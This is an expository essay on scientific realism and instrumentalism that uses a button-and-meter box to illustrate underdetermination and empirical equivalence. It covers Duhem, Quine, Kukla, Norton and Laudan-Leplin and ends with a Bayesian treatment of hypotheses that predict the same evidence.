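# Realism and Instrumentalism When Predictions Coincide: Whether Hidden Structure Can Be Inferred from Behaviour

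## Realism, instrumentalism and what it means for predictions to coincide

Scientific realism and instrumentalism are rival views in the philosophy of science about what a theory's success entitles people to believe. Many successful theories describe things nobody can see, such as electrons or mental processes. Realists hold that evidence can justify belief in what a successful theory implies about these things. Instrumentalists regard the theory as a tool for prediction and hold that its success does not justify that belief. The dispute is sharpest when two theories predict the same observations but describe different hidden structures, because observation then seems unable to favour either one. Anyone who tries to infer the inner structure of a closed system from its behaviour faces the same difficulty.

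It can arise with a simple box that has a button on top and a wire running from its side to a meter. While someone holds the button down, current flows and the meter's needle swings across. When they let go, the needle drops back. The obvious explanation is that the button closes a plain switch. But the button could also make a radio transmitter in the box send a signal to a circuit in another building. That circuit would do some calculation and radio back, and a receiver in the box would then power a relay (an electromagnet that pulls a switch shut). Someone who only presses the button and watches the needle would see the same thing either way.

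### Theories, predictions and unobservables

Here, a theory is a set of claims about what exists and how it behaves. A prediction is a claim about what someone will observe under stated conditions. The prediction "If you press the button, the needle will move" follows from both the switch theory and the radio theory.

Philosophers usually draw the line between observable and unobservable at the human senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* defines the observable as whatever people can perceive with their unaided senses under favourable conditions, which includes planets and platypuses but not proteins or protons. Scientists tend to use the word more broadly, for anything their instruments can detect. In the philosophers' sense, the relay in the box is observable even if nobody has yet seen it, because anyone could take off the lid and look. The radio waves and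 the electrons in the wire are unobservable. Hidden things like the relay are easily confused with unobservable ones, and the distinction matters a good deal.

By itself, neither theory yields a prediction about the needle. Each also needs auxiliary assumptions about the instruments and the surroundings, such as that the battery has charge, that the wire is sound, that the meter works and, in the radio case, that the distant circuit has power. If the needle fails to move, a believer in the plain switch can blame the battery and keep the theory. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in general, and it complicates every attempt to decide between theories by experiment.

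### Realism and two forms of instrumentalism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides realism's commitments into metaphysical, semantic and epistemological ones. For the wire, the metaphysical commitment is that whether electrons exist does not depend on what anyone thinks. The semantic commitment is that the sentence "electrons are moving along the wire" means what it appears to mean, and is true or false. The epistemological commitment is that evidence can give people good reason to believe it. Most realists reserve belief for mature, well-tested theories, expect even those to be only approximately true, and admit that any of them could turn out to be badly wrong.

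The opposing view is as old as modern science. Cardinal Bellarmine treated Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy as a useful device that fitted the appearances, while Galileo held that the planets really do go round the sun. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism* begins its history of the debate with them. The word "instrumentalism" came later, from the American philosopher John Dewey, who used it for a much broader attitude to ideas. According to the reference entry *Instrumentalism*, the positions that now carry the name share the conviction that people can make full practical use of a theory, either without believing its apparent claims about nature or, which is a quite different doctrine, without regarding it as making such claims at all.

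The more radical doctrine is that talk of unobservables, taken literally, is neither true nor false. Its best-known defenders were the logical empiricists, a movement of philosophers and scientists centred on Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s. They proposed that words for unobservables get their meaning from words for observables, so that "electron" might mean something like "white streak in a cloud chamber", a cloud chamber being a vessel of vapour in which charged particles leave visible trails. If that were right, a claim about electrons in the wire would really be a claim about buttons, needles and streaks, and two theories that agreed about those would have nothing left to disagree about. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the content of "electron" is open-ended, and no finite list of observations can exhaust it. Physicists keep finding new ways to detect electrons,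 and they don't think the word changes its meaning each time. The logical empiricists never solved this problem, and by the later twentieth century most philosophers had abandoned their programme.

On the milder doctrine, claims about electrons are true or false, but nobody needs to believe them. The main example is Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, published in 1980. Some philosophers would not call it instrumentalism, but it fits the definition used here, since on this view a theory's success is no reason to believe in the unobservable things it describes. It is also much harder to refute. It does not depend on a special account of what words mean, so the failure of the Vienna programme does not count against it. To answer it, a realist has to show that evidence can justify belief in electrons.

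### Three ways for predictions to coincide

Evidence underdetermines a choice between theories when it does not settle which of them to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. They did not buy six oranges, but they may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. How worrying underdetermination is depends on why the remaining candidates agree with the evidence, and there are at least three possible reasons.

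Theories are *data-equivalent* when they agree on all the evidence gathered so far. The switch theory and the radio theory are data-equivalent after we have watched the needle through a thousand presses, and the sensible response is to look for an observation on which they differ. The delay after the press is a good candidate. A radio signal covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a circuit 300 kilometres away would add at least two milliseconds for the round trip, plus a little more for the relay to move its contacts. A plain switch completes the circuit as soon as its own contacts meet. If a fast timer registers current within a tenth of a millisecond of that moment, we can rule out the distant circuit.

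A long delay would be less conclusive, because someone could have built a timer into an ordinary switch. A short delay isn't decisive either, because a defender of the radio theory can suppose that the circuit is in the next room and uses a fast transistor instead of a relay. That revised theory is again data-equivalent to the switch theory, so distinguishing them requires another test, such as enclosing the box in metal that blocks radio waves. All these tests depend on auxiliary assumptions about timers and enclosures, but they make progress, and while they do, a realist can reasonably wait and see. Waiting is less attractive when nobody has any idea what the next test would be.

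Theories are *empirically equivalent* when they agree on every observation that could ever be made. The switch and radio theories are not empirically equivalent, since opening the box would tell them apart. An example of van Fraassen's, adapted to the box, gives a pair that is. Newton's mechanics implies that no observer can detect a constant velocity that the whole universe shares. One version of the switch theory could therefore add that the universe is at rest, and another that everything in it, including the box and the laboratory, is drifting in one direction at the same steady speed. Both versions predict the same movements of button, switch and needle, and the same view with the lid off, so neither a better timer nor longer observation would help to decide between them. We could prefer one version on grounds other than observation, such as simplicity, or suspend judgement, or deny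 that the extra claim belongs in the theory. The last option seems right for the drifting universe. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that a rival of this sort only adds to a good theory a claim for which, according to the theory itself, nobody could have evidence, and that the natural response is to remove the claim. That response would be much harder to accept if the rivals disagreed about the parts of the theory that do the explaining.

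Two systems are *behaviourally equivalent* if they give the same outputs for all the same inputs. Suppose an engineer builds one box with a switch and one with a radio link, and adjusts the first until its delay matches the second exactly. No sequence of presses will then produce different meter readings. Yet the theory that a given box holds a switch and the theory that it holds a radio link are not empirically equivalent, because taking off the lid would decide between them. The first step is therefore to open the box. Where that is impossible or would wreck the system, the question becomes how much the inputs and outputs reveal when combined with assumptions about how such systems are built. Mathematicians have answered this question for some classes of machine. Someone who only wants current on demand loses nothing by leaving the lid on, unless the box relies on the radio link and the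 distant building loses power.

Behavioural equivalence also depends on what counts as an input and an output. Two boxes that match on "current or no current" may differ in delay, heat or stray radio emissions, and counting any of these as an output can distinguish them. A claim that two systems behave identically therefore means little unless it specifies the inputs and outputs.

*Two Black Boxes*, a fable by the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1992), shows how far a system's inner workings can differ from a reasonable guess about them. A copper wire joins two boxes. Pressing button *a* on the first box makes a red light flash on the second, and pressing button *b* makes a green light flash, without exception in a few billion trials. The scientists in the story guess that one button sends a low voltage and the other a high one, or that one sends a single pulse and the other a double. When they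 tap the wire, they find that every press sends a different string of 10,000 bits. Each box contains a computer with a huge store of statements about the world. Button *a* makes the first computer send a statement that it classes as true, and button *b* makes it send one that it classes as false. The second computer checks the statement against its own store and flashes the red or green light accordingly.

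Dennett invented the boxes, so they cannot show how often simple guesses fail in practice. They do show that billions of consistent trials can leave the mechanism undetermined when all the trials are of the same kind. Even after the scientists opened the boxes and could trace every step of the computation, they could not predict which new strings would turn the light red until the two programmers explained what the strings meant.

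### Induction and radical scepticism

Two older philosophical problems resemble this one. The first is doubt about induction. A thousand successful presses do not guarantee that the needle will move on the next, and there is always a possible theory that the box will work until some future date and then stop. However, observing the next press will settle whether the needle moves on that press, while no observation will settle in the same way whether electrons move in the wire. An instrumentalist who relies on the box tomorrow already accepts some induction, and so needs a reason to trust inferences about future needle readings but not inferences about what moves in the wire.

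The philosopher John Earman has tried to give a reason of roughly this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he studied the long-run reliability of Bayesian methods, which treat learning as revising probabilities in light of evidence. He found grounds, beyond a general distrust of these methods, to worry about hypotheses stated in a richer vocabulary than the evidence, which include hypotheses about unobservables. This gives the instrumentalist a reason to treat hypotheses about unobservables differently, though a realist can accept it and still think that many particular inferences to unobservables are sound.

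The problem is also distinct from radical scepticism. Descartes imagined a powerful demon who produces all our experiences, and such a demon could produce the experience of a moving needle without any box. Some of the rivals that philosophers have proposed to scientific theories are hardly better, such as the hypothesis that the world conforms to the accepted theory only when somebody is observing it. Stanford objects that such a rival threatens every belief equally, including the belief that there is a button, and so raises no special problem about the unobservable parts of science. The radio link is different because an engineer could build it, and someone can take it seriously while trusting their eyes completely.

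### How many philosophers are realists

*Survey Results*, from the online index PhilPapers, reports that 72.35% of the 1,689 professional philosophers who answered the question in its 2020 survey accepted or leaned towards scientific realism, and 15.04% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. Only about 23% of the philosophers invited completed the survey, so the figures may not represent the whole profession. On a separate question, about 96 respondents (5.44%) favoured scepticism about the external world. About 254 favoured anti-realism about science, so even if every sceptic was also an anti-realist, well over half of the anti-realists were not sceptics.

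Beebe and Dellsén surveyed 1,798 researchers in seven sciences and in the history and philosophy of science. Natural scientists tended to give more realist answers than social scientists or historians and philosophers of science did. *Physicists' views on scientific realism*, a survey of 384 physicists and 151 philosophers, also found that physicists leaned towards realism, slightly more than philosophers of science did.

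It is less clear what the 72% agree on. *What is Scientific Realism?* (Chakravartty and van Fraassen, 2018) is a written dialogue in which a realist and a leading critic cannot settle whether realism requires any belief in unobservables. Van Fraassen takes realism to be the view that science aims at true theories, which someone could hold while doubting that any current theory is true. Chakravartty replies that a realist who believed in no particular unobservable would be very peculiar. Chakravartty's version is the one that bears on what evidence can justify, but the survey question offered only the two labels, so respondents may have had either version in mind.

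The two camps may also be closer than their labels suggest. Stanford, in *Realism, Instrumentalism, Particularism*, argues that both sides have moderated their positions in response to the history of science, and that many self-described realists now share commitments with many self-described instrumentalists. Psillos (2022), in *Re-inflating Instrumentalism*, rejects any such reconciliation and argues that the two positions are still rivals.

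## The underdetermination argument and its two premises

The underdetermination argument is one of the main arguments against realism. Its aim is to show that evidence can never justify belief in a theory's unobservables, however successful the theory. Tulodziecki (2025), in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, sets it out with two premises, which amount to this:

1. *The rivals premise.* Every theory has rivals that are incompatible with it and empirically equivalent to it.
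2. *The equal-support premise.* Evidence supports empirically equivalent theories equally well.

It follows that evidence never justifies believing a theory rather than one of these rivals. The rivals must be incompatible with the theory, since otherwise we could believe both. The probabilities of incompatible theories cannot add up to more than one, so if the evidence leaves two of them equally probable, neither can have a probability above one half, which is too low for belief.

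Psillos words the equal-support premise as the claim that the only thing that counts in a theory's favour is that it entails the evidence. André Kukla words it as the claim that "empirically equivalent hypotheses are equally believable". The argument's conclusion is about belief, so it needs something like Kukla's version. Psillos's version, which most critics attack, is one possible reason for accepting Kukla's.

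The underdetermination argument claims that, for every theory, even all possible evidence would leave open whether to accept it over a rival. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, points out that nobody disputes some weaker claims. The data at hand often leave a choice open, especially when a theory is new, and some theories contain a part that no evidence could reach. The physicist Hendrik Lorentz, for example, insisted that the ether (the supposed medium for light) had a state of rest, although no observation could reveal which state it was.

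### Duhem and Quine on testing beliefs in groups

Much of the case for the rivals premise comes from Duhem's point that a theory yields predictions only together with auxiliary assumptions. His best-known example concerns the speed of light. Newton thought that light consists of particles, and that a ray bends as it enters water because the water attracts the particles and speeds them up. On the competing theory, light is a wave and bends because it slows down. In 1850 Léon Foucault used a rotating mirror to show that light travels more slowly in water than in air.

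Duhem denied that this result refuted the particle theory, though it appears to. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, he held that the experiment counted against the whole group of assumptions from which Newton's followers derived the higher speed, without showing which of them was wrong. A believer in particles could propose a different account of how water acts on them, or question the accuracy of the mirror. Duhem was sure that physicists could have built a particle theory to fit Foucault's result if they had wanted to. He added that even a real refutation of particles would not have proved that light is a wave, because it might be something else that nobody had thought of.

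Blaming an auxiliary assumption is sometimes right. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept the mechanics and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, and astronomers found Neptune in 1846. In 1859 Le Verrier tried the same thing with Mercury, whose orbit also departed slightly from the prediction, and proposed a small planet called Vulcan even closer to the Sun. Nobody found Vulcan, and Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained Mercury's orbit without it.

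From here, one could argue for the rivals premise on the grounds that whenever an experiment goes against a theory, its supporters can change an auxiliary assumption so that the theory's prediction matches the result. The repaired theory and its competitor then agree again. If a later experiment separates them, the supporters can make another repair, and so on for ever.

However, nothing guarantees that a suitable repair exists. Norton credits this objection to the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum, who argued that in some cases there is certainly no non-trivial repair. The reasoning also establishes only data-equivalence, because each repair fits the theory to results already obtained. It does not show that any single repaired theory agrees with its rival about every possible observation. Tulodziecki describes Newton's mechanics with Vulcan and general relativity without it as empirically equivalent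 until the eclipse of 1919, when Arthur Eddington measured how far the Sun's gravity shifts the apparent positions of stars. In the stricter sense used here, they were never equivalent, because they had always predicted different shifts.

Duhem didn't think every repair was reasonable. He relied on what he called good sense to judge when physicists should stop, and he praised Jean-Baptiste Biot for finally giving up the particle theory of light after defending it through one modification after another. But good sense is a weak method. Le Verrier twice posited an unseen planet to explain an anomalous orbit, with equally good sense as far as anyone could tell at the time, and he was right only once.

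The American philosopher W. V. Quine extended Duhem's point from physics to all beliefs. In 1951 he described our beliefs as a web that touches experience only at its edges. Suppose someone believes there are brick houses on Elm Street, goes to look and sees none. They could conclude that they were wrong about the houses, that they turned onto the wrong street, that brick doesn't look the way they thought, or that they are hallucinating. Quine argued that people can keep any belief if they make large enough changes elsewhere in the web, including changes to the laws of logic.

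Larry Laudan replied that this shows what people could do, not what it would be reasonable for them to do. In Tulodziecki's modern example, anyone determined to believe that the white trails behind aircraft are secretly sprayed chemicals can keep that belief if they also believe that meteorologists, airlines, regulators and environmental groups are all lying. It does not follow that the evidence is neutral about the trails. Quine could answer that our standards of what is reasonable are part of the web of belief and just as open to revision. But this answer applies to the houses on Elm Street as much as to electrons, so it gives no special reason to doubt unobservables.

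Quine never claimed to have proved the rivals premise. In 1975 he pointed out that swapping the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout modern physics produces a theory with the same observable consequences. The new theory contradicts much of what physicists assert, but only because it uses the two words differently. He asked whether theories always have equivalent rivals that no such rewording can reconcile with the original, and called this "an open question".

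*Quine's Underdetermination Thesis* (Johannesson 2022) proves that the thesis holds for a very large class of theories. These are the consistent theories whose axioms a computer program can list and that posit infinitely many unobservable things. Numbers count as unobservable things, so general relativity qualifies merely because it uses the real numbers.

Johannesson's proof shows that such a rival need not have much to do with physics. Johannesson takes a theory that posits numbers and writes a second theory that denies those numbers exist but posits other objects that do the same job. Johannesson then adds to the second theory a third set of number-like objects, and a statement about them that amounts to the claim that the rest of the theory is consistent. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic in it cannot prove its own consistency. Johannesson uses a consequence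 of that theorem to show that the original theory cannot reproduce the new one, no matter how its terms are redefined. The two theories agree about everything observable and can also agree about every electron. A physicist who learned of the second theory would have no reason to change their mind about anything in physics.

### Rivals made to order

Van Fraassen's example of the drifting universe comes from Newtonian physics. Newton believed that bodies move through a fixed, absolute space, so each body has an absolute velocity. But his laws relate forces to accelerations and don't depend on absolute velocity. Suppose a body's position at time *t* is *x*(*t*), and add a steady drift *v*, so that its position becomes *x*(*t*) + *vt*. Its velocity increases by *v*, but its acceleration stays the same. If everything drifts together, the distances between bodies also stay the same, and so do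 the gravitational forces, which depend on those distances. Newton's laws therefore hold equally well for any value of *v*. Each value, including Newton's own choice of *v* = 0, gives a different theory, and the theories are incompatible because the universe cannot have two absolute velocities at once.

Acuña argues in *Artificial Examples of Empirical Equivalence* that this example exposes a fault in Newton's formulation and has no bearing on the limits of evidence. Nobody needs the value of *v* to derive a prediction, and physicists and mathematicians have since reformulated the theory without it. They use a structure called neo-Newtonian spacetime, in which it makes no sense to ask whether a place today is the same as one yesterday. Velocity is then always relative, but acceleration is still absolute, which Newton needed to explain why water climbs the sides of a spinning bucket. To find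 a particle's average acceleration without referring to absolute space, we take an unaccelerated frame that moves with it at the start and another that moves with it at the end, and divide the difference between the frames' velocities by the elapsed time.

The remedy works well here, but it may not work everywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* point out that there is no general guarantee of finding a formulation that keeps what a set of rival theories share and drops the rest.

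Examples from physics cannot show that *every* theory has a rival. Kukla argued that showing this requires a recipe that works on any theory. His simplest recipe turns a theory T into the rival claim that T's observable consequences are true but T is false. Applied to a theory of electrons, it gives the claim that everything people will ever observe is just as it would be if the theory were true, but the theory is false. In another recipe, the universe is exactly like the one T describes, except that it depends on a machine that its makers occasionally switch off for repairs.

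Even the simplest recipe for an empirically equivalent rival has exceptions. Johannesson gives one in logical notation, which a light on a box can illustrate. Suppose a theory's observable claims leave open whether the light will ever flash, and the theory adds only that if it does flash, the box contains X-particles. Someone who accepts the observable claims but calls the theory false must hold that the light does flash and that there are no X-particles. The original theory did not predict a flash, so the two theories are not empirically equivalent. The exception is small because successful theories usually state unconditionally that their unobservables exist, and Johannesson shows that every such theory has an incompatible but empirically equivalent rival, though the rival may only change the names.

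In *Refusing the Devil's Bargain*, Stanford (2001) argues that his objections to demons and idle claims apply to all such recipes for producing rival theories. Recipes that work on any theory yield only "familiar philosophical chestnuts" like Descartes's demon, and recipes that start from a particular theory yield only idle additions to it. If a version with an idle addition is correct, someone who believes the original theory is still right about nearly everything. Tulodziecki sees a trade-off here, because the more general the method of producing rivals, the less those rivals threaten science in particular.

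The comparison with Descartes fits the switched-off machine better than it fits Kukla's simplest recipe, which leaves every observable claim unchanged and so doesn't threaten belief in buttons and needles. The recipe's weakness is that the theory it produces explains nothing, including why observations should keep turning out as T predicts if T is false. That theory could just as easily be called a refusal to believe T as a rival to it. Whether it deserves as much belief as T is the question at issue in the equal-support premise.

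### Rivals that scientists might take seriously

If recipes don't produce worrying rivals, the remaining way to support the premise is to generalise from real cases. Norton sorts the known pairs of equivalent theories as a jeweller sorts pearls, and the natural pairs are those that arose in the course of science. Lorentz's ether theory, suitably adjusted, agrees with Einstein's special relativity about how moving clocks slow down and moving rods shrink, but explains these effects differently. In the 1920s Élie Cartan and Kurt Friedrichs found a version of Newton's theory of gravitation in which gravity is a curvature of spacetime instead of a force, and bodies move just as they do in the original.

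Cultured pairs consist of credible theories that philosophers devised to make a point. For example, no measurement of finite precision could show whether positions in space correspond to all the real numbers or only to the fractions. Artificial pairs are ones that nobody would believe, and Norton counts those produced by Kukla's recipe as artificial.

There aren't many natural pairs, and Norton suspects that the members of each may be only two versions of the same theory. Earman was more worried. He pointed to Newtonian gravity and to models of general relativity whose overall shapes differ in ways that no light signal could reveal to an observer, even one who lived for ever. He thought a few such cases were enough to raise the suspicion that "only a lack of imagination" keeps us from finding them everywhere, though he conceded that they don't show how far the problem extends.

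Most philosophers of science have not shared this suspicion. The convincing cases all come from one highly mathematical part of physics, and they are weak evidence about, say, the germ theory of disease. Worrall (2011), in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, also argues that full agreement about everything observable is harder to achieve than people have recognised, because two theories that agree in this way must share many plainly theoretical claims. Philip Kitcher advises continuing to believe a good theory until somebody produces a serious rival. That seems sensible if scientists are good at thinking of the rivals that exist, but Stanford disputes on historical grounds that they are.

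In 1991 Laudan and Jarrett Leplin questioned whether anyone could ever establish that two theories are empirically equivalent. What scientists can observe changes as they develop new instruments, and so do the auxiliary assumptions they use to derive predictions. Two theories that make the same predictions today may therefore make different ones when combined with later assumptions. An instrumentalist who counts only what the unaided senses can detect as observable can deny that instruments extend what is observable. But readings on a new instrument are themselves observable, so the point about changing assumptions still holds.

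Norton's example of heat shows why it is risky to declare a difference untestable. The theory that heat is the motion of molecules predicts a minute chance that a kettle on a fire will freeze, while thermodynamics without molecules rules this out. Nobody will ever see it happen, so the kettle offers no practical way to test one theory against the other. Physicists separated the two theories by looking for cases that were easier to test.

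Defenders of the rivals premise usually reply by including the auxiliary assumptions in the theory. Instead of a theory of light, they consider a complete "system of the world", which covers all phenomena and contains every assumption needed to derive predictions about them. No outside assumption is then left to change, so two systems that make the same predictions will always do so. Carl Hoefer and Alexander Rosenberg accept Laudan and Leplin's argument for ordinary theories, and think that underdetermination is a problem only for complete systems. Acuña answers that we could never know that we had a complete system, because we might always discover a new kind of phenomenon that it doesn't cover. This doesn't prove that equivalent systems are impossible, but nobody has produced a pair of them, and scientists have to decide whether to believe theories that cover much less.

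Another reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, is that a theory's rival need not stay the same. Belief in the theory would always be questionable if there were always some rival that scientists could not yet rule out. This may be the more serious worry, but it replaces empirical equivalence with data-equivalence, and we would need evidence that such rivals keep appearing.

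### Whether equivalent theories have equal support

Laudan and Leplin argued that even if every theory has empirically equivalent rivals, the evidence might still favour one over the others, because a result can support a hypothesis that does not entail it.

One of their examples is continental drift. The theory implies that the regions of the Earth once had climates very different from their present ones, and that the magnetism of old rocks will often fail to line up with the present magnetic pole. In the 1950s and 1960s geologists gathered a great deal of evidence for the claim about magnetism. That evidence supported the theory of drift, and through it the claim about past climates, even though the climate claim entails nothing about magnetism. A second hypothesis about climate could have all the same observable consequences as the first but no connection with drift. The magnetic evidence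 would then support only the first. As Tulodziecki explains, whenever a theory entails two independent hypotheses, evidence for one can support the other by way of the theory.

Samir Okasha objected that this reasoning depends on two incompatible principles of confirmation. The first extends support from the claim about magnetism up to the theory that entails it, and the second extends support from the theory down to the claim about climate. If both principles always held, anything would support anything. For example, the movement of a needle supports the claim that the needle moved. That claim follows from "the needle moved and the Moon is made of cheese", so the first principle would extend support to this conjunction, and the second would extend it to the claim that the Moon is made of cheese. Carl Hempel discussed the conflict in 1945.

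Laudan and Leplin therefore need to restrict when evidence for one claim can support another in this way. A plausible restriction is that the theory has to supply a real connection between the two claims. Continental drift does, since a continent that moves to a new latitude gets a new climate while its old rocks keep their old magnetism, but nothing connects the needle with the cheese. Stating the restriction exactly would take a worked-out account of confirmation, which Laudan and Leplin did not offer.

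They also gave examples of results that a hypothesis entails but that are no evidence for it. The hypothesis that regular scripture reading brings on puberty in boys entails that boys who regularly read scripture will reach puberty, and they do. Nobody counts this in favour of the hypothesis, because the boys would have reached puberty anyway. Likewise, a cold that clears up after several days of drinking coffee is no evidence that coffee cures colds, because it would have cleared up without the coffee.

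These examples refute Psillos's wording of the equal-support premise, on which entailing the evidence is all that matters, but not Kukla's. The scripture hypothesis and the ordinary account of puberty are not empirically equivalent, since a study that included boys who never read scripture could distinguish them. To refute Kukla's wording, a critic needs two theories with the same observable consequences but different degrees of support.

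Norton offers such a pair, the theory of continental drift with and without the added claim that ghosts exist. He argues that the equal-support premise seems plausible only to people who assume a crude account of confirmation, on which evidence equally confirms every theory that entails it, perhaps with the help of auxiliary assumptions. On this account, adding ghosts would not reduce the theory's support, because drift plus ghosts entails everything that drift does.

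His counterexample is a geology in which the world began in 4004 BC with the fossils already in place. By design, it has the same observational consequences as ordinary geology. Yet geologists can date the standard eras fairly precisely by studying the fossil record in detail, while nothing in the record supports a beginning in 4004 BC over another date such as 8008 BC.

An instrumentalist might object that the two geologies are not strictly equivalent, because they disagree about whether dinosaurs ever lived. Dinosaurs are observable in the philosophers' sense, since anyone who had been there could have seen them. But an instrumentalist who believes in dinosaurs must think that fossils support their existence better than they support a creation in 4004 BC, although no observation anyone can now make would distinguish the two. So they accept that evidence can favour one of two theories that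 fit all the available observations equally well. If they deny that it can ever do this for electrons, they need to explain why electrons are different.

In another case, the theories differ only about unobservables. The mathematician Henri Poincaré imagined flat creatures living on a disc that is hot in the middle and cold at the edge. Everything on the disc shrinks as it cools, including the creatures and their measuring rods. They find that the distance round a circle is always more than 2π times its radius, and conclude that they live on an infinite surface with a non-Euclidean geometry. One of them suggests instead that they live on a finite flat disc and that their rods shrink. No measurement can decide between these theories.

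Hans Reichenbach applied the idea to real physics. He argued that we can keep any geometry we like for space if we posit a "universal force" that distorts all measuring instruments in the same way and that nothing can block. Richard Boyd replied in 1973, in a passage Acuña quotes, that a theory with such a force has less support than its equivalent without one. Known forces arise from matter or its motion, and this one does not. What physicists have learned about forces therefore counts against it, even though no measurement of distance does.

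Boyd's reply assumes that physicists have learned something about forces. Since forces are unobservable, an instrumentalist will say that this assumption is what is in dispute. The reply still works against anyone who uses the underdetermination argument to unsettle a realist, because a realist with other grounds for beliefs about forces can use those beliefs to choose between the two theories.

Accounts of confirmation that improve on the crude one often allow evidence to support one hypothesis more than another, even when both predict it. Some require that the evidence would probably not have occurred if the hypothesis were false. A trial that randomly assigns patients to a treatment can meet this condition, because the treatment is then the only systematic difference between the groups. Deborah Mayo argues similarly that a result may be a severe test of one hypothesis and hardly a test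 at all of another that also predicts it.

Norton adds that, contrary to what Duhem's followers may say, evidence can bear on one part of a theory much more than on another. When astronomers find the spectral lines of helium in sunlight, they rely on assumptions about the optics of their cameras. The result is strong evidence that the Sun contains helium, but at best slight evidence about cameras.

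Many realists also count simplicity, explanatory power and fit with other theories in a theory's favour. Instrumentalists agree that scientists use these qualities to choose between theories, but regard the choice as a matter of convenience. Tulodziecki has a different reason for doubting that these qualities can break ties in general, which is that the serious contenders in real scientific controversies all tend to have them.

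Earman thought that Laudan and Leplin had dismissed the problem too quickly. They had argued that philosophers came to believe in widespread underdetermination by confusing what a theory means with what counts as evidence for it. Earman replied that underdetermination is part of the wider question of how reliable our methods of inference are, so we cannot say how serious it is until we have specified a method. His criticism is fair. Although examples like continental drift show that equivalent hypotheses can differ in support, they don't show that any reliable method will pick out the true one, least of all in the hard cases from physics.

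### Which premise is weaker

The equal-support premise is the weaker of the two. Nobody has proved the rivals premise in a form that should worry a scientist, but nobody has refuted it either, and it is very nearly true if any incompatible theory that makes the same predictions counts as a rival. The equal-support premise, taken as a claim about all theories that make the same predictions, is false unless we adopt an account of confirmation on which evidence for continental drift also supports the existence of ghosts.

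The argument also has to use the same rivals in both premises. The rivals that we can construct for every theory are universes that depend on machines, bare denials of the theory, and theories that replace one set of numbers with another. There is little reason to think that evidence supports the first two as well as it supports ordinary physics, or that the third casts doubt on electrons. The equal-support premise is much more plausible for two models of general relativity that differ only where no observer could ever look. But such pairs exist only in some cases, so they give us a reason to suspend judgement about particular claims, such as the overall shape of the universe, and not about unobservables in general.

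A weaker version of the equal-support premise survives. Norton grants that, on the probabilistic account of confirmation, no number of observations can change the relative probability of two hypotheses with the same observational consequences. Their relative probability depends on how probable each was beforehand. On this account, anyone who prefers ordinary geology to a creation in 4004 BC is therefore relying on something besides the match between prediction and observation.

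## Dividing belief between hypotheses that predict the same evidence

The probabilistic account of confirmation rests on Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising the probability of a hypothesis in light of evidence. P(H) is the prior probability of a hypothesis H. P(E | H) is its likelihood, the probability that H gives to the evidence E. P(H | E) is its posterior probability, which is how probable H is once we know E. The theorem is:

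P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, averaged over all the hypotheses. It is the same whichever hypothesis we ask about, so it cancels when we divide the formula for one hypothesis by the formula for another:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

If H₁ and H₂ give the evidence the same likelihood, the first bracket equals 1, and the evidence doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities. The posterior probabilities then become the priors for the next piece of evidence, so the ratio stays the same however much evidence comes in, as long as the likelihoods stay equal.

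### A ceiling on confidence in one mechanism

Suppose the box with the button has a worn battery, and we are sure that it contains one of three things: a plain switch (probability 0.7), a radio link (0.2) or a faulty contact (0.1). The needle would move on nine presses in ten with the switch or the radio link, but on only one in ten with the faulty contact.

We press the button and the needle moves. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.63 for the switch, 0.18 for the radio link and 0.01 for the faulty contact. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.82, gives the posteriors. The table shows how the posteriors change if the needle also moves on the next two presses.

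| Presses | Switch | Radio link | Faulty contact | Switch or radio link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7000 | 0.2000 | 0.1000 | 0.9000 |
| 1 | 0.7683 | 0.2195 | 0.0122 | 0.9878 |
| 2 | 0.7767 | 0.2219 | 0.0014 | 0.9986 |
| 3 | 0.7777 | 0.2222 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |

The switch can gain probability only from the faulty contact. Once the faulty contact's probability reaches zero, the switch and the radio link share all the probability in their original ratio of 7 to 2, so the switch's probability can never rise above 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. A press that failed to move the needle would lower both probabilities, to 0.39 and 0.11, but their ratio would still be 7 to 2.

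No such ceiling applies to "the switch or the radio link", which approaches certainty, or to anything else the two theories share. Shared claims may concern unobservables. For example, both theories imply that electrons move along the wire when the needle swings, so we can be confident about the electrons without knowing the mechanism. An instrumentalist can reply by adding Kukla's simplest rival, that there are no electrons but everything looks as if there were. That puts a ceiling on confidence in electrons too, and its height depends on how probable the extra hypothesis was to begin with.

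The ceiling can be high enough for most purposes. If the switch starts out 1,000 times as probable as the radio link, the ceiling is 0.999. The ceiling also applies only when the likelihoods are exactly equal. If the radio theory gave each movement of the needle a probability of 0.89 instead of 0.90, and the box contained a switch, about 13,000 presses would typically multiply the odds on the switch by 1,000.

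### Where unequal priors could come from

When two hypotheses have equal likelihoods, sharing evidence can't bring people with different priors to agree on which is true. If one person gives the switch 0.7 and the radio link 0.2, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.7, a million presses will convince both people that the box contains one or the other, but they will disagree about which as much as they did at the start. Bayesians often say that the choice of priors doesn't matter much, citing theorems that people who start with different priors will come to agree as they share more evidence. These theorems fail for hypotheses with equal likelihoods, and according to the encyclopedia entry *Underdetermination Thesis, Duhem-Quine Thesis*, they hold only under conditions that ordinary scientific cases hardly ever meet.

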